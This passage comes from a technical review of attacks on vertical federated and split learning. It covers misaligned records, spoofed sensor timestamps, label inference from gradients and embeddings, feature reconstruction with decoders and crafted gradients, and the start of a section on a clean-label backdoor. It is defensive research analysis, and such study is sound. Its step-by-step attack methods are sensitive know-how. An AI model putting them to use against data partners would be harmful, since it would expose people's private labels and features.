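The first three datasets fit the theory, but the blood-donor result does not. Nock and colleagues suggest that faulty matching sometimes led the learning algorithm to use a wider range of features. The credit card result also calls for some caution, because the error was exactly 23.26% under many conditions, which suggests that those models mostly predicted the more common class.

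Matching records only within the same class brought the credit card error back to 23.26%. But this required both parties to know the labels, which an active party usually wants to keep private.

Adding a partner's data can make predictions worse if the records are poorly matched. Wu and colleagues linked each home in a Beijing price dataset to the nearest one in a rental dataset. The typical prediction error (the root mean square error) was 58.54, compared with 58.31 when the first party used only its own data. Their method, FedSim, reduced the error to 42.12 by linking each record to several similar ones and learning how much weight to give each. On other datasets, such as one of video games, linking only the closest match improved predictions.

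FedSim gives the active party similarity scores that reveal information about the other party's identifiers. Wu and colleagues add noise to the scores and calculate that one particular attack would recover less than one of 19,479 identifiers on average. The same noise gives practically no protection under differential privacy, a stricter standard that covers any kind of attack.

Both studies concern accidental errors, but a passive party could also misalign records on purpose. When the active party asks for customer 7, the passive party could process customer 8 instead. The embedding would still come from an unaltered bottom model, so it would look normal among that party's other embeddings. Only a comparison with the other parties' embeddings might expose the swap.

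The effect of a party shuffling its rows probably depends on when it does so. *Entity Augmentation for Efficient Classification of Vertically Partitioned Data with Limited Overlap* (Amalanshu et al., 2024) notes that training on mismatched records makes the model worse. But if a party shuffles its rows throughout training, the top model can learn to ignore that party's input, and the main harm is losing whatever its features would have added. Shuffling after honest training could do more harm because the top model already relies on that input.

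### False timestamps

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat et al., 2025) shows how much false timestamps can disrupt a system that matches sensor readings by time. It studies cars that combine camera images with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. In these cars, a separate network processes each sensor's data and a central computer combines the results. This structure is similar to vertical federated learning, though not an example of it.

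For each camera image, the computer picks the LiDAR reading with the closest timestamp and accepts the pair if the difference is within a set tolerance. It never checks whether the two show the same moment, so an attacker can deceive it by changing only the timestamps, either through a compromised sensor or by taking over the network's shared clock. In a test with four small computers, a malicious device was elected master clock and repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. The system kept accepting pairs whose true time differences exceeded its 0.1-second tolerance.

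Shahriar and colleagues tested trained models on data with one sensor delayed. With LiDAR one frame late, mean average precision for detecting cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100 on one dataset, and from 88.8 to 30.5 with a different model on another. A late camera had almost no effect on the first model and reduced the second model's car score by only 7.4%. The camera mattered more for tracking objects over time, and delaying it by three frames cut tracking accuracy for cars by 73%.

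The damage an attacker can do thus depends on how much the model relies on the sensor the attacker controls. The detection figures may overstate the danger for other tasks, because in detection a late reading puts a moving car in the wrong place even if the model still recognises it. A system that only distinguishes walking from falling would probably be less affected by a delay of a tenth of a second.

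Authenticated clock signals would prevent an outsider from posing as the master clock, but a compromised sensor could still put the wrong time on its own readings.

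## How a feature holder can infer the labels

Labels are often the most sensitive data, such as who defaulted on a loan, who made an insurance claim or who has a disease. A passive party never receives them, but training gives it a gradient for every training sample and a bottom model shaped by those gradients, both of which depend on the labels. It can often use the gradients to recover the label that the active party recorded, even a surprising one. The bottom model mostly helps it predict labels, with some errors, but this also works for people outside the training data. A party could sell the inferred labels, or use them to start a competing service or choose samples for a backdoor.

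### Gradients in a two-class task

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict default, with $y = 1$ for borrowers who defaulted and $y = 0$ for those who repaid. The top model turns the embedding $h$ into a single number $z$, called the logit, and then into a probability of default, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -y \log p - (1 - y) \log (1 - p)$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p - y)/(p(1 - p))$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1 - p)$. Multiplying them gives $\partial \ell / \partial z = p - y$, so by the chain rule the returned gradient is

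$$g = (p - y) \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}$$

The vector $\partial z / \partial h$ depends on the top model and the embedding but not on the label. The label affects only $p - y$, which is positive for everyone who repaid and negative for everyone who defaulted.

A top model with two weights might compute $z = 0.6 h_1 - 0.8 h_2$. Then $\partial z / \partial h$ is always $(0.6, -0.8)$, a vector of length 1.

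| Predicted probability of default | True label | Returned gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 (repaid) | (0.03, −0.04) | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1 (defaulted) | (−0.57, 0.76) | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 (repaid) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 (defaulted) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

When the model predicts a 0.05 probability of default, the gradient for a borrower who defaulted is 19 times as long as the gradient for one who repaid, and it points in the opposite direction. At a probability of 0.5, which is typical of an untrained model, the gradients are equally long but still point in opposite directions.

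The passive party knows neither $p$ nor the weights, but it can compare the gradients with each other. In a batch of 1,000 borrowers with 50 defaults, it would see 950 gradients pointing one way and 50 pointing the other. Since defaults are rarer than repayments, it can tell that the smaller group is the defaults without knowing any labels. Adding other passive parties doesn't prevent this, because each party's gradient contains the same factor $p - y$.

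Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) turned both properties into attacks in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*. Two-party split learning is vertical federated learning with one passive party. The norm score is the length of a sample's gradient, and the direction score is the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the gradient of a known positive sample. They measured leakage by the AUC, the probability that a random positive sample scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the score separates the classes perfectly.

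On Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements, the norm score had an AUC above 0.9 and the direction score reached 1 at the points Li and colleagues examined in the first 500 training steps. On ISIC, a set of skin images in which fewer than 2% show cancer, both were close to 1 throughout training. The direction results assume that the attacker already has one positive gradient from each batch, which Li and colleagues chose as a worst case. An attacker without that gradient could instead count how many of a batch's gradients lie within 90 degrees of a sample's own. If more than half do, the sample belongs to the larger class.

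In a top model with several layers, $\partial z / \partial h$ varies between samples, so the direction separates the classes only if these vectors all point broadly the same way. Li and colleagues found that the vectors did so in experiments on Criteo. They attribute this to activation functions such as ReLU, whose slope is never negative. But the weights between the layers can be negative, so the pattern is not guaranteed in every network.

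A party willing to break the protocol can also test individual samples. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the party replaces a sample's embedding with one from a class it knows. A small returned gradient suggests that the sample belongs to that class, because the prediction agrees with the label. In the lending example, an embedding that produces $p = 0.95$ would return a gradient of length 0.05 for a defaulter and 0.95 for anyone else.

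### Balanced classes, many classes and late training

If half the borrowers default, the gradients still form two groups, but the feature holder can't tell from the groups' equal sizes which one contains the defaulters. Knowing one borrower's label is enough to identify both groups.

Gradient length can remain informative too, as Li and colleagues show with an invented example. Half the samples are positive, and a tenth of the negatives look exactly like positives. The best possible model gives the positives and their lookalikes a probability of 10/11, and the other negatives a probability of 0. The error $|p - y|$ is then 1/11 for every positive, 0 for 90% of the negatives and 10/11 for the other 10%. If $\partial z / \partial h$ has about the same length everywhere, a random positive has a longer gradient than a random negative 90% of the time.

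More classes make the attack harder because the gradients no longer point in just two opposite directions. With one trained layer, the passive party sees only the gradient $W^\top (s - y)$, where $s$ is the predicted probabilities, $y$ is the correct answer and $W$ is the unknown weights. An untrained model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so $s - y$ is −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for the others. These vectors are identical for two samples of the same class and roughly perpendicular for samples of different classes, with a cosine of −1/9. The attacker therefore has to sort the gradients into ten groups and match each group to a class.

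In *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, Liu and Lyu (2022) infer the labels by clustering gradients with K-means. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. They scale all gradients to the same length and use one labelled sample per class as the starting centres.

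When the model was cut at the last layer, the attack recovered every training label in six datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When the cut came directly after the input layer, the attack still recovered 99.9% of the labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 74.5% on CIFAR-10, which contains small photos in ten classes. On CIFAR-100 it recovered 22.1%, about 20 times the rate of random guessing. The derivation of the attack assumes that the angles between gradients equal the angles between the vectors $s - y$, which is true only for special choices of $W$, so the high accuracy is better evidence for the attack than the derivation is.

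As training continues, $p$ approaches $y$ on tasks that the model can learn well, and the gradients shrink towards zero. Their directions also vary more in tasks with many classes, since a cat mistaken for a dog produces a different gradient from one mistaken for a deer. Liu and Lyu saw the accuracy of their attack fluctuate in later rounds on two datasets and recommend attacking early. On ambiguous tasks the gradients may never become small, which could explain the steady leakage on the skin images. A passive party can save the gradients from the first rounds and analyse them later, so the weaker signal at the end offers little protection.

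Another group of attacks uses gradient matching. The attacker builds a stand-in for the top model, guesses the labels, and adjusts both until they produce the gradients it received. According to Liu and Lyu, one such attack reached 97.0% to 99.9% accuracy when the model was split two or three layers from the end, but the attacker needed to know how common each class was.

### Clustering the embeddings

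The active party sends no gradients during prediction, but a passive party can still use its trained bottom model to compute embeddings for any sample whose features it has. These embeddings may form groups that correspond to the labels.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, exploit this in two-class tasks.

1. The passive party takes a batch of its own embeddings and subtracts their average.
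2. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and measures how far each one lies from the average along that direction.
3. It divides the samples into a near group and a far group.
4. If positives are rare, as in advertising, it labels the larger group negative and the smaller one positive.

On Criteo this gave an AUC of about 0.78, and still close to 0.75 when the active party added noise to the returned gradients. The whole model's AUC on new samples was also about 0.78, so the passive party could rank people almost as well as the system it had helped to train. The gradient attacks did much better, with an AUC above 0.9 on the same kind of data. Many people who look likely to buy something never do, and the passive party cannot reliably identify them from embeddings.

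When the classes are balanced, group size does not reveal which group is positive, so Sun and colleagues suggest labelling the group with the larger distances positive. An attacker with one labelled sample per class would not need this rule.

Liu and Lyu also applied K-means to embeddings, with the model split at the last layer. On CIFAR-10 it identified 99.7% of the training labels but only 72.3% of the labels of new images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 81.4% and 26.0%. If the groups came only from natural similarities between the images, accuracy should be about the same for training images and new ones. The gap suggests that the bottom model had partly memorised the training labels.

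The attack in *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) needs no labelled samples. The attacker clusters its raw features before training, then tries every way of assigning class names to the clusters. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares the resulting gradient with the real one. The assignment with the closest match is probably correct. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, so a faster version handles two classes at a time and needs only 190 simulated models.

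The attack was 92% to 97% accurate on a breast cancer dataset and more than 80% accurate on MNIST. But it requires features that cluster by class, and Jiang and colleagues set all the top model's initial weights to positive values. Networks normally start with both positive and negative weights, so the attack may work less well against an ordinary system.

### Completing the stolen half of the model

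A passive party with a few labelled samples can replace the missing top model with one of its own. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this model completion in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. After normal training, the attacker adds new layers with random weights to its bottom model. It then trains the combined network on its few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones, using the network's confident predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled samples. The labelled samples could come from a company's own employees.

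The table below shows how accurately the attacker inferred the labels in tests where it had half of each photo, half of each text or half of the advertising features.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels the attacker knew | Training samples | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 10 | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| CINIC-10 (photos) | 10 | 40 | 72.1% | 54.4% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 10 | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% |
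| Criteo (advertising) | 2 | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% |

With only ten known labels on CIFAR-10, the attack reached 65.5% accuracy on training images. The same procedure with an untrained bottom model reached 11.6%, barely above guessing, so joint training clearly helped the attacker. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from label information, since a network trained on images without labels would probably also beat random weights.

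The attack works best when the attacker's features matter to the joint model's predictions. On Criteo, its accuracy was close to that of guessing when the attacker had an eighth of the features. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested a malicious training procedure, in which the attacker enlarges the updates to its bottom model so that the top model relies on it more. This raised the attack's accuracy to about 60% on Criteo with the same share of features, and from 72.1% to 78.2% on CINIC-10's training images. The malicious training barely changed the joint model's accuracy, so the active party would have little reason to suspect it.

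If the attacker has few labelled samples, the added layers can memorise them instead of learning a general rule. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a newer method that counters this by randomly changing some labels during the attacker's training.

### A re-examination in 2026

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks*, Liu and colleagues argue that much of the success of clustering and model completion comes from test data whose visual groups match the labels. Handwritten digits, for example, fall into ten visual groups that match their ten labels, so an attacker could find the right groups even if its bottom model had learned nothing about the labels.

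Their argument rests on the claim that the mutual information $I$ between a layer's output and the label grows with depth. If $T$ is the output of a layer in the bottom model, and the label $Y$ depends on the features $X$ only through $T$, then

$$I(T; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(T; Y \mid X)$$

The last term, the information that $T$ adds about $Y$ once $X$ is known, is zero because the layer computes $T$ from $X$ alone. They base their conclusion on the term not being negative, but since it is zero, the proof shows only that the information stays the same.

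They also prove that all the parties' embeddings together contain at least as much label information as any one party's. This proof is sound, and it helps explain why their estimates of label information jump at the cut layer, where the top model first combines everyone's features. As they divided the same features among more passive parties, up to 16, the jump grew and the estimates for each bottom model fell. Liu and colleagues call this "model compensation", meaning that the top model makes up for the weaker bottom models. Some of the decline in the bottom models' estimates is unavoidable, though, because each party has fewer features.

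To test the attacks, they kept the images but merged the original labels into fewer classes. For MNIST, one new task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even. For CIFAR-10, one task was to sort images into five groups, such as cats with dogs and deer with horses. The joint models' accuracy on the new tasks differed from their accuracy on the old ones by less than two percentage points.

Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so Liu and colleagues rescaled the attackers' accuracy. They divided each accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplied it by the chance level of the original task. The table compares the original task with the third new task, which is furthest from the original labels. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photos of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

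| Dataset | Clustering, original task | Clustering, new task (rescaled) | Completion, original task | Completion, new task (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.5% | 17.0% | 93.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.7% | 10.9% | 29.6% | 15.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SVHN | 20.5% | 9.6% | 64.5% | 14.5% |
| GTSRB | 36.3% | 4.4% | 64.7% | 7.3% |

Liu and colleagues describe the attacks' earlier success as "largely an illusion", but the rescaling makes the decline look much larger than it is. In the odd-or-even task, chance is 50%, so even a perfect attack would score only 100 ÷ 50 × 10 = 20%. The 17.0% for clustering means the attacker labelled 85% of the digits correctly on average, though results varied widely between runs. The 18.7% for completion means 93.3% were correct, almost the same as on the original task.

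A fairer comparison would measure how much of the gap between random guessing and perfect accuracy an attack closes. For the completion attack on MNIST, this share falls from 93% on the original task to 87% on the odd-or-even task. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 22% on the original task to 34% on the five-group task, where the attack's raw accuracy was 47%.

The odd-or-even result suggests that the bottom model did learn the new labels. Even digits look no more like each other than like odd digits, so an attacker relying on natural visual groups should do poorly. Liu and colleagues also report that mutual information between features and labels falls along with the rescaled accuracy, but this adds little evidence because merging labels can only reduce that information. Its maximum drops from 3.3 bits with ten equally common classes to 1 bit with two.

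Liu and colleagues seem to have tested the new tasks on models that already had the defence described below, because the scores for the original task are almost identical to those they report elsewhere for their earliest cut layer. With a later cut, clustering on SVHN started at 73.0% instead of 20.5%.

Their main warning is still reasonable, because people who repay loans and people who don't are unlikely to fall into separate natural groups in phone records. Clustering should therefore work less well there than on digits. But the results do not show that model completion fails on such tasks, and Liu and colleagues still regard both attacks as a potential threat.

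They also tested gradient attacks. Inferring the label from the gradient's signs still worked where there was no trained top model. They add that this attack is mostly limited to two classes, but Fu and colleagues used it to recover every training label with 100 classes. Clustering the gradients was very inaccurate and sometimes worse than guessing, even on MNIST with one passive party. This contradicts Liu and Lyu, who report an accuracy of at least 99.9% on the same dataset. The networks differed, but neither study explains such a large gap. Since Li and colleagues also found strong leakage on other data, an active party should not assume that gradient clustering will fail.

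### Moving the cut layer forward

As a defence, Liu and colleagues propose cutting the model at an earlier layer. This leaves the passive parties with shorter bottom models, whose embeddings make the labels harder to infer. The table shows how the attacks' accuracy changed when the cut moved from the second-to-last layer to the fifth-to-last.

| Dataset | Clustering, late cut | Clustering, early cut | Completion, late cut | Completion, early cut |
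|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

Every score fell, and further tests with wider, narrower and deeper networks showed the same trend. But the claim that moving the cut by three layers reduces the attacks to random guessing holds at best for clustering on CINIC-10, where chance is 10%. Completion remained far above chance on every dataset and hardly changed on MNIST, so it would still work well for an attacker who can obtain a few labelled samples.

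The joint model's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points and mostly rose slightly. Most of these gains were smaller than the usual variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that an earlier cut improves predictions, but the results do suggest that it does little harm to accuracy. The defence moves work from the passive parties to the active party, although Liu and colleagues call it free of overhead because the total number of layers stays the same. This shift could suit a system with weak edge nodes and a powerful cloud server.

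A dishonest passive party may be able to undo a change in the cut's position. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose the depth of its own bottom model as long as the embedding has the agreed size. It could secretly add three layers, and the active party could not check this directly. Moving the cut also does little against gradient attacks, since Liu and Lyu recovered nearly all MNIST labels even with the cut directly after the input.

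An earlier cut also puts honest passive parties at risk. With fewer layers between the raw features and the embedding, the embedding sent to the active party may retain more of the original data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a compromise between protecting labels and protecting features, but they leave the best position for the cut to future work.

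## How private features can be reconstructed

An embedding from an early cut may be close to the raw data, but the active party cannot read the features directly from it. The active party normally doesn't know the bottom model that produced the embedding, and many combinations of features and weights give the same numbers. An attacker therefore needs other knowledge, such as the other party's weights, the fact that a feature can only be 0 or 1, or similar records about other people.

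### Solving for the missing values

The earliest attack of this kind used the model's predictions rather than embeddings. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) considers an active party that knows every weight in the trained model and sees its predictions. If the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the active party can use simple algebra to recover a missing feature.

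Suppose an insurer has feature $a$ and a maker of wearable devices has feature $b$. Their model computes the logit $z = 0.5a + 2b - 1$ and the probability of a claim, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The insurer knows the weights and knows that $a = 1$ for a customer. From the prediction $p = 0.731$, it can calculate that $z \approx 1$ and therefore that $b \approx 0.75$.

1. The logit is $z = \ln(0.731/0.269)$, which is about 1.
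2. The equation becomes $0.5 + 2b - 1 = 1$.
3. The customer's private value is therefore $b = 0.75$.

With two unknown features, this single equation would have infinitely many solutions. Models with more classes give the attacker more equations. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $v_k$ its predicted probability, then

$$\ln v_k - \ln v_{k+1} = z_k - z_{k+1}$$

A model with $c$ classes therefore gives $c - 1$ equations. If the equations are independent, the attacker can solve exactly for up to $c - 1$ unknown features. On a dataset with 48 features and 11 classes, Luo and colleagues recovered ten features without error. When there were more unknowns than equations, they chose the solution with the smallest values, which was still much more accurate than random guessing on some datasets.

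The attack works even if encryption hides every intermediate value, because it uses only the model and the final predictions. Rounding the predictions to one decimal place stopped it, but rounding to three had little effect. In the insurer's case, rounding 0.731 to 0.7 would change the estimate of $b$ from 0.75 to 0.67.

Passive parties can also help the attacker by sharing their own features, which leaves fewer unknowns. A party is most exposed when all the others collude against it. A passive party could do the calculation alone if the system gave it the weights and predictions.

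### What changes with a neural network

A neural network's layers are not linear, so the attacker can no longer find the missing features by solving a few simple equations. An attacker that still knows all the weights can train a second network, called a generator, to estimate those features from the attacker's own features and some random numbers. The attacker runs each estimate through the known model and adjusts the generator until the predictions match the real ones.

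Luo and colleagues tested this attack on several kinds of model, including a logistic regression on bank marketing data with 40% of the features unknown and all values scaled to between 0 and 1. In that test, the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between guesses and true values, was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak benchmark, since always answering 0.5 would have given an error of between 0.16 and 0.18. The attack did no better than this constant guess when the generator could not use the attacker's own features, so most of its success came from correlations between the two parties' data.

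The generator becomes more accurate as the attacker collects more predictions. Repeating a query about the same input can also help the attacker. In tests of *PRIVEE* (2025), a newer defence against feature inference, the attacker's error after $T$ such queries was roughly proportional to $1/T$.

In standard vertical learning, however, the active party does not know the passive party's weights. Ye, Jiang and colleagues prove in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning* that this can make reconstruction impossible. For example, a party with features 3 and 4 and weights 1 and 2 computes $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 11$. Features of 5 and 0 with weights of 2.2 and 0.4 also give 11. Rotating the first set of features and weights together produces the second, and ordinary gradient descent keeps their outputs equal. A party with the rotated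 features and weights would therefore send exactly the same values throughout training, so an attacker could not tell which version was real.

The proof covers both curious and malicious active parties, but it assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the features. Ye and colleagues claim that it also extends to Adam, a popular training method. This does not follow, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the two versions would start to send different values. The guarantee is therefore narrower than they suggest, although the difference does not give an attacker a practical method.

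### Searching for yes-or-no features

Many sensitive features have only two possible values, such as whether a patient has a symptom. Ye and colleagues use this to recover such features when the passive party runs only its share of the network's first layer and sends the result before any nonlinear step.

1. The active party collects the outputs for many samples in a table with one row per sample.
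2. Each private feature is a weighted sum of the table's columns, but the attacker does not know the weights.
3. If the passive party has $d$ features, the attacker picks $d$ suitable rows and tries every pattern of zeros and ones on them.
4. Each pattern fixes the weights, which then give a value for every other sample. If all those values are also 0 or 1, the attacker has probably found a real feature.

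With 12 features there are only 4,095 patterns to try, excluding the all-zero pattern. Each additional feature doubles the number, so 50 features would require about $10^{15}$.

The attack recovered every binary feature with 100% accuracy on six public datasets, in which the passive party had 6 to 12 features. These included gender in credit records and 12 indicators of COVID symptoms. The attack also worked on a feature with four categories, which the system had converted into four binary columns.

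Ye and colleagues tested two countermeasures. One adds random noise to the output. In the table, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest level they tested. The other, which they call masquerade, adds binary decoy features and slightly compresses the real ones, so that the search finds the decoys instead.

| Dataset | Attack accuracy with noise | Model accuracy, no defence | Model accuracy with noise | Model accuracy with decoys |
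|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 68.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| Credit cards | 47.6% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| Nursery applications | 54.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Forest cover | 67.4% | 95.3% | 77.8% | 95.6% |
| COVID symptoms | 71.5% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Monkeypox | 57.2% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 67.3% |

Noise was a poor defence for the forest data. It reduced model accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, and the attack still recovered more than 95% of the values in some runs. Decoys preserved accuracy better on that data and increased training time by 8% to 12% across the datasets.

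One or two decoys are not enough, because an attacker can find a decoy, keep only the samples where its value is 0, and search again. This recovered 90% to 98% of the real values in the bank and credit data. The model accuracies in the table are for 13 to 20 decoys, enough to give almost every sample its own combination of decoy values. Ye and colleagues argue that having so many combinations defeats the repeated search, but they tested that search only against one and two decoys.

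The attack fails if the bottom model includes a nonlinear layer before the cut, so it mainly threatens devices that do almost no processing of their own.

### Learning to invert embeddings

For deeper bottom models, an attacker can train a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into features. The decoder needs training examples, so most of these attacks assume that the active party has an auxiliary dataset of complete records about other people or objects from a similar population.

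With this data, the active party can train an imitation of the bottom model and then a decoder for the imitation's embeddings. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) shows that this simple version fails because the imitation can represent the data differently from the real bottom model, even when it is just as useful for predictions. Its decoder therefore does not work on the real embeddings.

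The SDAR attack trains a copy of the passive party's bottom model, using two discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell real examples from fake ones. One discriminator compares the copy's embeddings with the passive party's, and the attacker trains the copy to fool it. The other helps the decoder produce realistic data. Although the active party follows the protocol throughout, SDAR reconstructed CIFAR-10 photos with a mean squared error below 0.025, even with a fairly deep bottom model.

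The result depends heavily on the setting. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested SDAR on CIFAR-10 with the passive party holding half of each image and measured an error of 0.307. The studies may scale pixel values differently, but that would probably explain only a fourfold difference. The networks and the division of the images also differed.

An attacker could train a decoder more directly if it had matching pairs of features and embeddings. For example, an insurer might have its staff wear the device maker's watches and share their readings. Yao and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an active party to insert known records into another party's data, because the parties would normally prohibit it. But the insurer's staff could add known records as ordinary customers, without breaking into the maker's systems.

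### Crafted gradients

A malicious active party can use the gradients it returns to train the bottom model to behave like a network that the party already knows how to invert. Yao and colleagues use this approach, which removes the need to imitate the bottom model.

1. Before joint training, the attacker uses auxiliary data to train an encoder, which produces embeddings, and a decoder, which recovers the features from them. It then freezes the encoder.
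2. During joint training, it replaces the top model with a discriminator that learns to recognise both the class of an embedding and whether it came from the encoder or the passive party.
3. It returns gradients that push each of the passive party's embeddings towards what the encoder would produce for that class.
4. The passive party applies these gradients as usual, and its bottom model gradually becomes more like the encoder.
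5. The attacker feeds the resulting embeddings to its decoder.

The gradients passed two existing tests for malicious training because they still depend on the labels. An older attack, FSHA, works similarly but does not use the labels.

The next table gives the mean squared error when the passive party had half the features and the auxiliary dataset was a tenth the size of the training set. Images and tabular data use different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

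| Dataset | SDAR (follows the protocol) | FSHA (crafted gradients) | URVFL (crafted gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 0.307 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Tiny ImageNet photos | 0.136 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| Credit card customers | 0.533 | 0.503 | 0.419 |
| IoT network traffic | 1.608 | 1.577 | 1.382 |

URVFL is consistent with the proof by Ye and colleagues, because its auxiliary records are outside knowledge. Its accuracy depends on how closely those records resemble the target data. When the attacker had pictures of clothing instead of digits, the error on MNIST rose from 0.013 to between 0.11 and 0.23. Using the wrong type of network for the encoder raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.03 to 0.25.

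The attack is also more accurate when the active party has features of its own. In a test on the credit data, the attacker tried to recover 30% of the features. Its error was 0.52 when it held the other 70% and 0.83 when it held none. Yao and colleagues had rescaled each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. A cloud server that had only labels would therefore have learned fairly little about these customers.

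### What attackers recovered from sensor data

The ten features that Luo and colleagues recovered exactly are summaries of electric current measurements from motors, and the 11 classes are different motor states, including various defects. The attacker therefore obtained part of the electrical data used to diagnose faults. That result required a logistic regression with known weights, so it does not carry over to a system whose bottom models are private neural networks.

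The test on IoT traffic did use private neural networks, and reconstruction largely failed. URVFL's error of 1.38 was lower than that of the older attacks, but still higher than the error from guessing the average for every feature. Dividing the same private features among five passive parties raised the error to 1.98. These errors are averages over 42 features, so a few features could have been reconstructed accurately even though most were not.

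Attacks were much more successful on images, which are the closest of the tested data types to camera data. Structural similarity measures how closely a reconstructed image matches the original, with 1 meaning they are identical. URVFL scored 0.59 on CIFAR-10, and a variant that trains all its networks at the same time scored 0.81. Both scored only 0.30 on the more varied Tiny ImageNet photos. This is close to the limit used by *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for data marketplaces, which treats images below 0.3 as unrecognisable to people.

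None of these tests used heart rates or radar reflections. Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to be similar, which helps a decoder fill in details. Some sensor recordings have comparable patterns over time, so reconstruction might work better on them than on the traffic data.

### How deep to cut

An early cut leaves a weak device with less computation to do and helps protect labels, but it does not always reduce the data the device sends. In a digit-recognition network that *LightSplit* (2026) tested, the embedding at the earlier cut has 1,152 numbers, more than the 784 pixels in the original image.

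In the same tests, an earlier cut exposed more of the private images. The attack was UnSplit, which needs no auxiliary data but assumes the attacker knows the bottom model's architecture. The attacker guesses both the image and the weights, then adjusts them until they produce the embedding the attacker received. The attack recovered visible parts of the digits when the cut was at layer 2, but the reconstructions were mostly degraded when it was at layer 4.

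UnSplit can work without similar data partly because image networks apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. Most rotations of the pixels would not fit this pattern, which rules out many of the alternatives in the proof by Ye and colleagues. An attacker who knows the architecture therefore already has useful outside knowledge.

In *CausShield*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of network depth in vertical federated learning with two passive parties. In examples from CIFAR-10, the error of what appears to be the same attack rose with each additional layer.

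| Position of the cut | Reconstruction error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| Layer 8 | 0.074 | 0.255 |
| Layer 9 | 0.076 | 0.260 |
| Layer 10 | 0.095 | 0.200 |
| Layer 11 | 0.130 | 0.213 |

At layer 12, the attacker could not recover any details. Structural similarity fell less steadily than error rose, so a difference of one or two layers may not matter much.

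A cut deep enough to stop UnSplit may not stop an attacker with similar data. Zhu and colleagues confirm that depth makes reconstruction harder, but SDAR produced accurate images at a depth where older attacks that follow the protocol failed. Zhu and colleagues also found that wider bottom models leak more because their embeddings contain more numbers. A device that cannot run more layers could therefore send a narrower embedding.

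PrivaDE chooses the cut layer by trying to reconstruct images from each candidate layer and accepting a layer if the structural similarity to the originals is below 0.3. This is more reliable than choosing a layer number in advance, since networks differ, but a stronger attack than the one used in the test could still reconstruct images from an accepted layer.

Jiang and colleagues propose filtering the embedding to remove details that are irrelevant to the task. When they tested the filter against URVFL on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error was 0.069 and the model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 69.2%. They count this as a successful defence because the error is above 0.025, although they require more than 0.1 against UnSplit. The structural similarity was still 0.415, which would fail PrivaDE's test. The passive party also has to train the filter during joint training, which took up to 30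 iterations per round in these experiments. On a weak device, this could use up the computing power that an early cut was meant to save.

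## A backdoor planted without labels: the universal adversarial attack

A passive party that can identify likely defaulters can use that knowledge to control predictions as well as to spy on borrowers. Chen and colleagues developed such an attack for their credit scenario, in which the lending platform is the likely attacker. Their universal adversarial backdoor lets one passive party push almost any record into a class of its choice without needing any labelled samples.

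The attack builds on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that make a trained model misclassify many different inputs. For example, one faint pattern can make an image classifier mislabel any picture it covers. Chen and colleagues compute such a change from the gradients that the active party returns during training, then use it as a backdoor trigger. The poisoned training samples keep their correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack.

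### Computing the trigger

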